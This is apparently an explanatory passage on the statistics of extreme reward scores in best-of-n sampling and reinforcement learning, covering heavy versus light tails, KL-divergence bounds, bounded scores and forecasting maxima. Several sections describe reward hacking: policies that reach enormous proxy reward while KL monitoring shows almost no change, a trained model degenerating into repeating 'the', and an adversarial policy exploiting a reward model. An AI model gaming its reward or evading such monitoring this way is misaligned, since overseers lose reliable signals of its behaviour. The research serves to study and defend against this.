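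A lognormal score exceeds t with probability roughly e^(−(log t)²/(2a²)), where a is the standard deviation of the log score. Because (log t)² grows more slowly than any multiple of t, the tail is heavy, meaning it falls more slowly than any exponential. But (log t)² also grows faster than any multiple of log t, so the tail falls faster than any power of t. The lognormal is therefore outside the Fréchet domain, which contains only power laws and their close relatives.

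The Gumbel law follows from the Gaussian case. The highest of n Gaussians is close to b + G/b, where b is now the Gaussian's characteristic largest value and G follows the Gumbel law. The highest lognormal score is therefore close to

e^(ab) · e^(aG/b)

As n grows, a/b shrinks and e^(aG/b) approaches 1 + aG/b, which is a shifted and rescaled Gumbel variable. The fluctuations grow in absolute terms but shrink relative to the maximum. For a power law, they stay proportional to the maximum as n grows.

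The approach is slow, as with everything that depends on the Gaussian b. On a log-log plot of the tail, a power law is a straight line with slope −α, while a lognormal is a curve that gets steeper. With a = 1, the lognormal's slope is −2.7 at the score that one draw in 100 exceeds, −4.0 at one in 10,000, and −6.2 at one in a billion. At practical values of n, a lognormal can easily be mistaken for a power law, which is why its gain at n = 100 matches that of the Pareto with α = 3.

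Stretched exponentials with p below 1 are also heavy-tailed members of the Gumbel domain, but for some purposes they belong with the power laws. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study what can be inferred about true reward from an extreme score. They group lognormal, Pareto, Student-t and stretched-exponential errors together, separately from Gaussian errors. The same grouping determines whether KL divergence limits the expected score.

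### The winner's lead over the runner-up

Under a power law, the best response usually beats the second-best by a wide margin. The expected margin is n times the expected gain from the n-th draw, because that draw is the best with probability 1/n. For Pareto scores with tail index α, it is exactly E[M]/α at every n, where M is the maximum score. This is a third of the expected maximum when α = 3 and two thirds when α = 1.5.

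| Scores | Expected lead at n = 100 | Expected lead at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.36σ | 0.25σ |
| Exponential | 1σ | 1σ |
| Stretched exponential, p = 1/2 | 2.3σ | 4.4σ |
| Lognormal, a = 1 | 2.1σ | 5.5σ |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 2.4σ | 11.2σ |

Removing the top response from 10,000 with Gaussian scores lowers the maximum by a quarter of a standard deviation on average. With Pareto scores, the drop is more than 11 standard deviations, nearly three times the total gain from best-of-10,000 sampling with Gaussian scores.

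The gain also varies widely between runs. For Pareto scores with α = 3 and n = 10,000, the best score is less than 26σ above the mean in half of all runs and more than 113σ above it in one run in a hundred. The expected gain, 32σ, is higher than the median because a few runs have very large gains. A plot of measured gain against n, made from a few dozen runs, would be noisy and would mostly lie below the theoretical curve.

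The same dominance appears inside a single score if the score is a sum. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution subexponential if the sum of two independent draws, X₁ + X₂, is about twice as likely as X₁ alone to exceed a high threshold. Lognormals, power laws and stretched exponentials with p below 1 are subexponential. A large sum of such draws is large because one of them is, whereas a large sum of Gaussian draws usually means that both are moderately large. Adding up many heavy-tailed contributions therefore produces a score that looks Gaussian in the middle, by the central limit theorem, but keeps a heavy tail further out.

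### Why KL stops limiting the reward

Suppose a policy behaves like the base policy except that it scores above some high threshold t with a small probability δ, larger than the base policy's 1 − F(t). Within the responses above t, and within those below it, the relative probabilities stay as they were. The change adds roughly δ · t to the mean score, or somewhat more, and the KL divergence is approximately

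δ · log( δ / (1 − F(t)) )

For a given δ, the policy gains about t/log(1/(1 − F(t))) points per nat. With standard Gaussian scores this rate is about 2/t, so it falls as the policy targets rarer responses. With exponential scores the rate is 1 at every threshold. With Pareto scores and α = 3 it is t/(3 log t), which grows without limit. The rate grows without limit for any heavy tail, because log(1/(1 − F(t))) then grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t.

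Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, and any positive M and ε, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence below ε from the first. Their proof sets δ = c/t. As t grows, the mean rises by at least c in the limit, while the divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/(1 − F(t))), which tends to zero by the definition of a heavy tail. Since c can be any number, a positive bound on the KL divergence, however small, does not limit the expected score.

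The reward rises without limit while the divergence falls if δ shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with δ = 1/t^0.8 and a Student t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has a tail index of 3. The table uses the same δ for Pareto scores with α = 3.

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | Gain over the mean | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
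| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 2.5σ | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 2.5% | 4.3σ | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.063% | 10.9σ | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.0016% | 27σ | 0.0005 |

The policy in the last row gives an ordinary answer more than 99.99% of the time. Monitoring only its KL divergence would show almost no change from the base policy, yet its average score is 27 standard deviations higher.

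The result for score distributions also holds for language models. A model writes by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so some token-by-token policy can produce any given distribution over finished texts. The construction multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its score, so the divergence between the new and original policies equals the divergence between their score distributions.

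The paper proves the opposite for light-tailed scores, where a bounded KL divergence implies a bounded mean score and the gain goes to zero with the divergence. The argument that produced the Gaussian and exponential ceilings applies whenever the average of e^(s·r) is finite for some positive s. For lognormal scores, stretched exponentials with p below 1 and all power laws, the average is infinite for every positive s, so there is no ceiling. The Gumbel domain contains distributions of both kinds, so the limit law alone is not enough to determine whether limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean score.

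The theorem proves that such policies exist but leaves open whether training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to end with both the reward and the divergence growing than with the divergence vanishing. In one experiment, designed to make the problem easy to find, they trained a one-billion-parameter language model with PPO and added to its reward a heavy-tailed term based on how often the response used the word "the". The training code automatically adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. Early in training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" rather often. Later, its responses consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed 10⁹. Clipping the reward, which they did not do, would have prevented this.

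### Best-of-n under the same tails

Best-of-n cannot match the policies in the last table, because its KL divergence depends only on n, and a larger gain requires a larger n, which raises the KL. With Pareto scores and α = 3, best-of-10,000 gains 32σ at a KL of 8.2 nats. The policy in the last row achieves most of that gain with a KL of a few ten-thousandths of a nat.

The protection disappears if a chatbot uses best-of-n on only a random fraction of requests. Its gain is then that fraction of the best-of-n gain, and its divergence is at most the same fraction of log n − 1. With n = 10¹² and best-of-n used on one request in a thousand, Pareto scores give a gain of 15.6σ with a divergence of at most 0.027 nats, while Gaussian scores give a gain of 0.007σ. Zhang and colleagues use a similar selector to show how KL-type measures fail under stretched exponentials with p below 1. Their selector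 returns the highest of n scores a fraction c/log n of the time and a random one otherwise. As n grows, the mutual information between the scores and the choice, the counterpart of KL for a selector, stays bounded, while the expected score grows at least like (log n)^(1/p − 1).

In practice, sampling takes too much compute for this to happen. The chatbot above draws a billion responses per request on average. Whatever the tail, each further draw adds less than the one before, so for a fixed average number of draws, concentrating them on a few requests always lowers the gain. With Pareto scores, an average of 100 draws per request gains 5.5σ if every request gets 100, and 0.32σ if one request in a hundred gets 10,000. Reinforcement learning avoids this extra sampling, because a model that has learned to produce an extreme response produces it in a single draw.

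Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem, and they propose replacing the KL penalty in reinforcement learning with a Rényi divergence. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average, over responses from the new policy, of the ratio q(y)/p(y). KL averages the logarithm of the ratio instead, so a few enormous ratios can have little effect on it. In the four rows of the last table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 3.3 to 6.4, 12.9 and 19.3 nats as KL falls. They prove that a limit on Rényi divergence limits the expected score for every stretched-exponential tail. The proof doesn't include power laws, but a limit on the order-2 divergence also works for those with α above 2, because the exponential of that divergence is 1 + χ² and the inequality gain ≤ σ√χ² requires only a finite variance.

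For best-of-n, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(n²/(2n − 1)), which is 3.9 nats at n = 100, compared with a KL of 3.6. The two measures differ by less than log 2 at every n and rank values of n in the same order. A Rényi penalty changes which policies reinforcement learning can reach, but for best-of-n, limiting the divergence is equivalent to limiting n.

### What reward models' tails look like

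Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of scores from two reward models that were small even for 2024, when they published. One had 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, had 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling alone to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores for Llama's texts looked roughly Gaussian, with a longer lower tail. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify because their upper tail was heavier than a Gaussian's, and an estimate of 1/α from the highest scores was about 0.2 (a power law with α = 5) but changed as the researchers included more scores. Overall, they judged the models light-tailed.

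They also searched for high-scoring inputs directly, with a method for finding adversarial prompts. The best input scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but the log-probability of Llama writing it was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and raise the average score by about 0.02. The search therefore found nothing like the theorem's responses, which have extreme scores and add little KL divergence, though the researchers note that it covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. No reward model is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because a finite set of inputs has a highest score. The practical question is whether a model's scores follow a heavy tail up to values large enough to matter.

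A sample of 16,000 scores gives little evidence about whether the tail is heavy. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, a forum post about predicting maxima, uses human height as its example. Heights follow a Gaussian only to within two or three standard deviations of the mean, and a forecast that extends the Gaussian further underestimates how tall the tallest people are. The post models such data as a Gaussian with a Pareto tail attached at some number of standard deviations. If the tail starts at 3σ and the density is continuous there, the Pareto tail index α has to be about 9.8. Among 16,000 draws, this distribution produces on average 1.3 scores above 4σ and a pure Gaussian produces 0.5, a difference too small to see in a plot. The characteristic largest value at n = 10,000 is 3.9σ for the joined distribution and 3.7σ for the Gaussian. At a million draws, the values are 6.2σ and 4.8σ. The Pareto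 tail would hardly matter for best-of-n at ordinary n, but because it is heavy, a KL constraint would give no guarantee.

Later measurements mostly agree with the 2024 ones within the range they cover. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 completions from each of several partial answers and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a much newer reward model. In the two cases they show, both from one competition mathematics problem, the middle of the distribution is irregular but the upper tail follows a Gaussian closely. Zhang and colleagues say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts similar to the models' training prompts, and they had to make the scores heavy-tailed artificially for most of their experiments.

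Two apparent findings of heavy tails come from bounded scores. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated 1/α for toxicity scores of text from four language models and got values between 0.9 and 1.2, which would make the mean barely finite or infinite. But the scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. After converting them to log-odds, Zhou found values between −0.18 and 0. The scores were pooled over 30,000 prompts, with one response to each, so they reveal little about the score distribution for any one prompt. Zhou describes the result as a light tail, but a value of 0 only places the scores in the Gumbel domain, which also includes the heavy-tailed lognormal. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, rescaled scores to run from 0 to 1 and found tails ranging from light to heavy across 500 prompts. By a heavy tail, they mean that many responses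 score close to 1.

The clearest case of a heavier tail in a real reward model comes from a deliberate attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to output token IDs that score highly on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, whether or not they form readable text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores was clearly heavier than a Gaussian's, and a Rényi penalty reduced the excess. The tail therefore depends on the policy that writes the responses as well as on the reward model that scores them. Best-of-n samples only from the base policy, so it would encounter such token sequences only when that policy produced them by accident.

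## Scores with a ceiling, ties and rescaling

Many scores have a known ceiling. A response can pass at most 100% of the tests in a suite, a judge marking out of 10 can give at most a 10, and a reward model that outputs a probability stays below 1. As n grows, the expected maximum of such scores levels off at a speed that depends on how often responses score close to the ceiling.

### How fast the gap closes

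Let g be the gap between a response's score and the ceiling. Suppose a random response lands within g of the ceiling with probability g^k, where k plays the part of α in the Weibull law. Uniform scores on 0 to 1 have k = 1. Responses crowd against the ceiling if k is below 1 and are sparse there if k is above 1. The smallest of n gaps exceeds g with probability (1 − g^k)^n, and integrating this over g gives

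expected gap = Γ(1 + 1/k) · Γ(n + 1) / Γ(n + 1 + 1/k) ≈ Γ(1 + 1/k) · n^(−1/k)

| k | Expected gap, n = 1 | n = 64 | n = 1,024 | Draws needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.0005 | 0.000002 | 1.4 times as many |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.028 | 4 times |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 16 times |

Halder and Pehlevan (2025) analyzed a case with k = 1/2 in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their model is a linear regression that answers each question with a number drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation s. The selector gives each answer a score equal to minus its squared distance from a target. If the selector is the "teacher", the rule that generated the training data, the target is the correct answer and the ceiling is 0. They proved that the expected squared error of the best of n answers then falls like 1/n².

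The exponent follows from the geometry. An answer has squared error below g if it lies within √g of the target. Let f be the density of answers at the target. For small g, the probability of landing that close is about 2f√g, so k = 1/2 and n^(−1/k) = 1/n². To get the constant, note that the distance from the target to the nearest of n answers is approximately exponential with mean 1/(2fn), and the mean square of an exponential variable is twice its squared mean. The expected error is therefore 1/(2f²n²). If the Gaussian is centered a distance Δ from the target, this becomes

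expected error ≈ π · s² · e^(Δ²/s²) / n²

The model's bias changes the constant but not the exponent. Compared with an unbiased model, a bias of 2s multiplies the error by 55 and a bias of 4s by about 9 million, so the formula only becomes accurate at very large n.

The rate also depends on how many numbers the answer contains. If it contains d numbers and the error is the squared distance, k is d/2 and the error falls like n^(−2/d). With d = 10, a thousand times as many draws cut the error only by a factor of four.

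### Pass or fail

If a checker gives 1 to a correct response and 0 to any other, and the base policy is right with probability p, the expected maximum is the chance that at least one draw is correct:

E[M] = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each draw succeeds with probability p = 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% for 10 draws and 99% for 44. The chance that none succeeds is approximately e^(−np), which shrinks faster than any power of n. Yano and colleagues show that this exponential rate requires a perfect checker. With an imperfect reward model, the failure rate may shrink only as a power of n, if it approaches zero at all.

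Even with a perfect checker, the failure rate can fall more slowly when averaged over many questions than it does for a single question. The questions still unsolved after n draws are mostly those whose chance p of a correct answer per draw is below about 1/n. If the share of questions with p below x is proportional to x^a, the average failure rate falls like n^(−a). In one of Halder and Pehlevan's experiments, a reward model specialized in mathematics picked among language models' answers to grade-school problems. The error rate followed a power law in n, but the exponent differed from their theory's. This is weak support for the theory, because a mixture of easy and hard problems could also produce a power law, without any squared distances.

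### Bounded scores in the Gumbel domain

Yano and colleagues assign bounded scores to the Weibull domain, with the beta distribution as their example. The example is correct, but the rule has exceptions. Halder and Pehlevan quote the test for a smooth distribution: as t approaches the ceiling, the ratio

(ceiling − t) · density(t) / (1 − F(t))

must approach a positive constant, which is then k.

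Suppose a reward model's internal score X is a standard Gaussian and its output is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−X)), which turns log-odds into a probability. Near the ceiling the gap is about e^(−X), so an output within g of 1 requires X to exceed about log(1/g), and the probability of this falls faster than any power of g as g shrinks. The ratio in the test is 2.9 at the output that one response in 100 exceeds, 4.1 at one in 10,000 and 6.2 at one in a billion, and it grows without limit. The output distribution therefore belongs to the Gumbel domain, and the gap between the maximum and the ceiling shrinks roughly like e^(−√(2 log n)), more slowly than any negative power of n.

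A fit of k = 2.9 around n = 100, where the characteristic gap is 0.089, would predict a gap of 0.004 at a million draws, but the actual gap is 0.0085. If X instead has an exponential upper tail, the sigmoid does produce a power of g. For example, the output is exactly uniform when X is standard logistic.

### One ranking, three scales

A sigmoid changes the growth law of the maximum reward but not the order of the responses. Other increasing transformations do the same. Suppose three reward models score a response with percentile u as u, −log(1 − u) and (1 − u)^(−1/3). Each score increases with u, so best-of-n returns the same response under all three, with the same KL divergence from the base policy. But the scores follow a uniform, an exponential and a Pareto distribution with α = 3, respectively, so their maxima follow different growth laws.

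| n | KL (nats) | Expected maximum of u | Of −log(1 − u) | Of (1 − u)^(−1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 | 2.93 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.990 | 5.19 | 6.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 7.49 | 13.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.9999 | 9.79 | 29.2 |

The maximum grows like n/(n + 1) on the uniform scale u, log n on the exponential scale and n^(1/3) on the Pareto scale. On u, more sampling can add almost nothing after 100 draws, while on the Pareto scale each tenfold increase in n adds more than the one before. The user would receive the same text in both cases, because rescaling the scores doesn't change which response ranks highest.

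The score Φ⁻¹(u), built from the same ranking, is Gaussian and gives the square-root law. The law therefore reflects the units of the score as well as the optimization, because the scale determines how many points the score gains per nat of KL divergence. Transforming each prompt's scores to be Gaussian would remove even the bend that Gao and colleagues found in their proxy curves.

Jacobson and colleagues define a reward model only by the property that, for a fixed prompt, people should prefer responses with higher scores. Any increasing rescaling of the scores preserves this property and, as Gui and colleagues point out, leaves the winner's true reward unchanged. Beirami and colleagues define a "calibrated reward", which replaces each score with its percentile and gives tied responses the middle of the percentile range they share. Several methods for training a model to imitate best-of-n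 rely on this transformation.

Rescaling affects methods that use the size of the scores, such as soft best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty cannot limit a heavy-tailed reward, but their result no longer applies once the reward goes through a sigmoid, because the reward then stays between 0 and 1.

Differences between scores are informative when the scale has a fixed meaning, such as seconds of running time or the log-odds that a labeler prefers one response to another. Suppose the log-odds scores for a prompt are Gaussian with σ = 1. At n = 64, the reward model ranks the winner above a new response 98.5% of the time, but the log-odds imply that a labeler would choose the winner only about 87% of the time, because many of its margins are small. The first figure depends only on the order of the scores, so cubing them would not change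 it. The second could not be calculated from the cubed scores in the same way, because their differences are no longer log-odds. The second figure also depends on how well the reward model is calibrated among its highest scores, where it may have been trained on few comparisons.

### Repeated responses and ties

The analysis so far assumes that no two responses get exactly the same score, but language models often give the same short answer many times. Suppose the highest-scoring response has probability p under the base policy. Best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 1%, this is 63% at n = 100 and 99.3% at n = 500. Once n is far above 1/p, further draws barely raise the expected maximum.

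The KL divergence also levels off as n grows. It approaches the divergence of a policy that always returns the top response, which is −log p, or 4.6 nats for p = 1%. The usual formula is only an upper bound when responses can repeat, and it passes 4.6 nats at n = 271 and keeps growing. Beirami and colleagues' simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

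Their construction of the best-of-n policy also shows why the formula is a bound. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per response, ordered by score, with lengths equal to the responses' probabilities. Drawing a response is then the same as picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n keeps the highest of n points. The formula is exact for the points, but recording only which stretch a point fell in discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence. Different responses with tied scores also merge into one stretch if the winner among them is random.

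How far can the formula be off? Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws are the same response. At n = 64, an error below 0.01 nats is guaranteed if two draws coincide less than about once in 800,000 pairs, which is plausible for long answers. It fails for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", and for two such prompts they found the formula too high even at n of about 20. They also propose an estimate that uses the probability p(y) of the response actually returned. A rough version is

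log( (1 − (1 − p(y))^n) / p(y) )

On average this is never too low, but it is up to one nat too high when n · p(y) is small. Curves of reward against KL that use the standard formula are conservative, because the true divergence is the same or lower.

Saturation can be temporary. In another of their examples, the three best responses have probabilities of 10^(−5), 10^(−3) and 10^(−1), with the best the rarest. The divergence levels off near 2.3 nats, then starts to climb again when n is around 1,000 and once more when n is around 100,000. The expected maximum, plotted against log n, climbs in the same steps, so a flat stretch is poor evidence that the score has reached its ceiling.

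Ties also limit the selected response's win rate against a new response from the base policy. Without ties, this rate would be n/(n + 1). If a tie counts as half a win and the base policy gets the top score with probability p, the rate can't exceed 1 − p/2. For example, if a judge scores out of 10 and gives 5% of responses a 10, then 96% of best-of-64 runs will contain at least one 10. The judge can only choose at random among the 10s, and the selected response's win rate by the judge's scores stays below 97.5%.

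### Best-of-Tails

Hsu and colleagues' Best-of-Tails method estimates the shape of the tail from the gaps between the scores and their ceiling, and uses it to decide how aggressively to select. They divide the scores by the maximum possible reward so that the ceiling is 1, and model the chance of a gap below g as g^(1/κ), so κ is 1/k. They call the tail heavy when κ is large.

The estimate is a version of Hill's estimator, which statisticians use for power laws. It takes the K highest scores, compares each one's gap with the gap of the next score down, number K + 1, and averages the logarithms of the ratios:

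κ ≈ average over i = 1 to K of log( gap(K + 1) / gap(i) )

This works because, under the model, the logarithm of such a ratio is exponential with mean κ. For example, if K is 2 and the three smallest gaps are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, the estimate is the average of log 4 and log 2, about 1.04, which is close to the κ of 1 for uniform scores.

For small κ, the method selects almost like soft best-of-n, with weights exponential in the score. For large κ, the weights become closer to linear in the score and favor the top responses less. Hsu and colleagues argue that this more cautious weighting suits large κ because errors in the reward model do more damage there.

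The experiments on Best-of-Tails used three sets of questions with checkable answers (two in mathematics, one in mathematics and chemistry), three base policies of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models. A fourth test used open-ended instructions, with another reward model standing in for true reward. Each prompt had at least 4,096 generated responses, and each method was run for n up to 1,024. With ordinary best-of-n, true reward often rose and then fell as n grew. The linear rule avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails usually reached a higher true reward than either, though in some settings it only matched one of them. These experiments test the selection rule as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence that the gaps follow a power of g.

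The estimate is noisy at practical values of n. Its relative standard error is about 1/√K. Hsu and colleagues set K to √n, so the error is about 35% at n = 64 and 18% at n = 1,024. They warn about pools of fewer than 50 responses and about score distributions with several peaks.

The estimate also depends on the scale. Squaring every gap leaves the ranking unchanged but doubles κ. The position of the ceiling matters even more. Uniform scores on 0 to 1 have κ = 1, but if the reward model's maximum possible score is 2, dividing by 2 leaves every gap above 0.5, and the estimate from 1,024 responses drops to about 0.016. A prompt on which the base policy never comes near the maximum reward would therefore look light-tailed whatever the shape of its scores. Gui and colleagues propose a tail statistic based on ranks, which stays the same under any increasing rescaling, but unlike Best-of-Tails,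 it requires labels of true reward.

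## Predicting the maximum at large n from a small sample

Suppose a developer has 100 scored responses to a prompt and wants to predict the best-of-1,000 score before generating the other 900. The pool estimator only covers n up to 100, because a pool of 100 contains no subset of 1,000. Resampling with replacement doesn't help, because it can never produce a score above the pool's highest. Nine times out of ten, the best of the 1,000 responses would be among the 900 new ones. A forecast therefore has to assume something about the upper tail beyond the observed scores.

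### A Gaussian fitted to the top tenth

Li and colleagues assume that the upper tail is Gaussian and leave the rest of the distribution free. Their method keeps only the top tenth of the scores and finds the Gaussian whose own top tenth would have the same mean and standard deviation. For a Gaussian cut off below its z-th standard deviation,

mean of the tail = μ + σλ, variance of the tail = σ²(1 + zλ − λ²)

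where λ is φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)). The top tenth starts at z = 1.28, which makes λ 1.755 and the tail's standard deviation 0.411σ. Dividing the observed standard deviation by 0.411 gives σ, and subtracting 1.755σ from the observed mean gives μ. The forecast is μ plus σ times the expected maximum of n standard Gaussians. Here μ and σ describe the Gaussian that matches the tail, so they can differ a lot from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores.

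Suppose the top five of 50 scores are 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4. Their mean is 1.8 and their standard deviation is 0.363. Matching these to the mean and standard deviation of the top 10% of a normal distribution gives σ = 0.88 and μ = 0.25. The expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24, so the forecast is 0.25 + 0.88 × 3.24 ≈ 3.11 for n = 1,000. For n = 10,000 it is 3.65.

If the highest score were 2.9 instead of 2.4, the estimate of σ would rise to 1.31 and the forecast for n = 1,000 to 3.85, a bigger change than ten times as many draws would make. If the tail is Gaussian, the large-sample standard error of the n = 1,000 forecast is roughly 1.9σ/√j, where j is the number of scores kept. That is 0.08σ for a sample of 5,000 but about 0.6σ for a sample of 100, and going from best-of-100 to best-of-1,000 raises the expected maximum by only 0.73σ. Fitting a Gaussian to all 100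 scores would cut the standard error to about 0.25σ, but this assumes that the middle of the distribution is Gaussian too.

Li and colleagues prove a bound on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most a constant times

√(log n · log(1/δ) / m) + (1 − α/2)^n

where m is the sample size and α is the share of responses in the Gaussian part of the distribution. They set α to 0.2 and fit only the top half of that part, to stay clear of its edge. The estimates of μ and σ have errors of order 1/√m, and the forecast multiplies the error in σ by the Gaussian expected maximum, which is at most √(2 log n). So with the same sample, the bound for a million draws is only about 1.4 times the bound for a thousand. The last term covers the chance that all n scores miss the top tenth, and it is already below 0.00003 at n = 100. The bound takes the Gaussian tail as given, so it doesn't cover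 the error from a tail of some other shape.

The evidence for that shape comes from the two sets of 5,000 scores described earlier. On a plot of the sorted top fifth against the fitted Gaussian's quantiles, the R² was 0.9957 for one set and 0.9989 for the other, compared with 0.9851 and 0.9707 for a Gaussian fitted to all the scores. R² on such a plot is high even for the wrong tail, because sorted numbers always rise, and a perfectly exponential tail would reach about 0.975. The figures still favor the Gaussian, and histograms for nine more partial answers, to randomly chosen competition problems, look similar. But all this evidence comes from one language model with a billion parameters and one family of reward model, and 5,000 scores are too few to check the fit beyond the top one in 5,000.

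### Using the forecast to direct a search

Li and colleagues use the forecasts to decide which openings to sample from. Their search generates several openings of 100 tokens, completes each one a few dozen times, and forecasts the best score each opening would reach with the whole budget. It then uses the remaining draws on the opening with the highest forecast. For a budget of 1,000 draws, it tests 8 openings with 65 completions each. For a budget of 100, it tests 2 openings with 20 completions each, so each forecast uses the top two scores.

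On 30 competition mathematics problems, with the one-billion-parameter model and a budget of 1,000, the search reached a total reward of 120.2 and plain best-of-n reached 92.9, a difference of about 0.9 points per problem. At a budget of 500, choosing the opening by its forecast gave 91.2, compared with 61.5 when choosing it by its average score. However, the paper also reports a total of 119.8 for plain best-of-n on the same problems with only 700 draws, which is inconsistent with the 92.9 because more draws should not lower a total of maxima by that much.

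Even if the larger gains hold up, they are only indirect evidence of how accurate the forecasts are. The search only has to rank the openings roughly correctly, so it would be unaffected if every forecast were 0.5 points too high. A developer deciding whether to pay for 1,000 draws needs an accurate estimate of the maximum itself.

Some of the gain should appear however accurate the predictions are, because the openings differ in average score. In a simplified model where openings have Gaussian average scores and completions add Gaussian variation of the same size, Li and colleagues prove that for large n the search does at least as well as plain best-of-n with n^1.125 draws. For n = 1,000, that would be about 2,400 draws.

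### From n to a tilting strength

Faria and Smith needed the opposite conversion. They wanted to know which strength s makes the exponentially tilted policy correspond to best-of-n for a given n. They set the tilted policy's mean score, μ + sσ², equal to the refined Gaussian location of the winning score, μ + σb, which gives

s = b/σ

With σ = 1, best-of-64 corresponds to s = 2.20 and best-of-1,000 to s = 3.12. These values match only the most likely score, not the spread.

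They drew their simulated scores from a Gaussian, so the close Gumbel fit from n = 32 onwards doesn't show that real scores are Gaussian. The real scores they collected seem more complicated. They scored 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school mathematics problems and fitted two overlapping Gaussians to the scores for each problem. They saw the same two-part pattern with all three of their reward models, and suspect that it comes from training reward models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

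For such a mixture, they keep only the component with the larger standard deviation and replace n with the number of draws expected to come from it, so a component with 70% of the responses gets 0.7n draws. This is correct for very large n but can be badly wrong at smaller n. Suppose that 70% of responses have mean 0 and σ = 1, and the other 30% have mean 2 and σ = 0.5. The rule puts the best of 64 near 2.1, but the characteristic largest value of the whole mixture is 2.8, because the maximum nearly always comes from the narrower component. The wider component becomes as likely to produce the maximum only at about 9,000 draws.

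### Peaks over a threshold

Hydrologists usually let the data choose the type of tail. They pick a high threshold t, keep the amounts by which observations exceed it, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to those excesses:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/h)^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is positive for a power law (where it equals 1/α), zero for an exponential tail, and negative for scores with a ceiling. A theorem of Balkema, de Haan and Pickands from the 1970s justifies the choice: for any distribution in one of the three domains of attraction, the excesses over a high enough threshold come close to this form. If a share p of the scores exceeds t, the forecast for ξ below 1 is

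E[M] ≈ t + (h/ξ) · (Γ(1 − ξ) · (np)^ξ − 1)

and for ξ = 0 it is t + h · (log(np) + 0.577).

The method needs many high scores. Suppose the sixth-highest score in the invented sample is 1.3 and we use it as the threshold. The five excesses over it average 0.5, and three fits with that same average give very different forecasts at large n.

| Fit | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
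| Gaussian tail | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Generalized Pareto, ξ = −0.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Generalized Pareto, ξ = 0 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Generalized Pareto, ξ = 0.2 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 8.6 |

Five scores are too few to determine the tail shape. The standard error of the shape parameter ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√j, where j is the number of excesses over the threshold, so for ξ near 0 it is about 0.45 with five excesses. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100 excesses, or 1,000 scores if the threshold is the 90th percentile. Assuming a Gaussian avoids this noise by fixing the shape in advance, but this helps only if the shape is right.

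Jacobson and colleagues compared several fits on real scores, with 960 scores per prompt and 100 prompts for each of 24 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset. Each fit used a first batch of responses to estimate the true percentile of the batch's best score. A generalized Pareto tail was less accurate than their preferred fit at every batch size tested. A Gaussian fitted to the whole batch put the best of 240 scores 1.4 percentile points too low on average, so real scores above that level were rarer than the Gaussian implied. Their preferred fit rescales r and then treats e^r as exponential above the median, which makes its upper tail fall off faster than a Gaussian's. If that shape held far beyond the sample, the maximum would grow only like log log n. But the test measured how well each fit placed the highest score already drawn, which is much easier than predicting where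 the next few thousand scores would land.

They used the estimates to decide whether a second batch was worth drawing. When waiting time was ignored, their policy matched the reward of best-of-40 with 10% fewer responses. With each prompt's exact score distribution, it would have needed 25% fewer, so much of the possible reduction depends on better estimates of the tail.

### Forecasting rare behaviors

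The tests that extrapolate furthest in this literature concern rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small evaluation how badly the worst of many thousands of user queries would go. For each query they measured the probability p that the model produces a given harmful output. The largest p among n queries is then the maximum of n independent draws, as in best-of-n, with queries in place of responses and p in place of reward.

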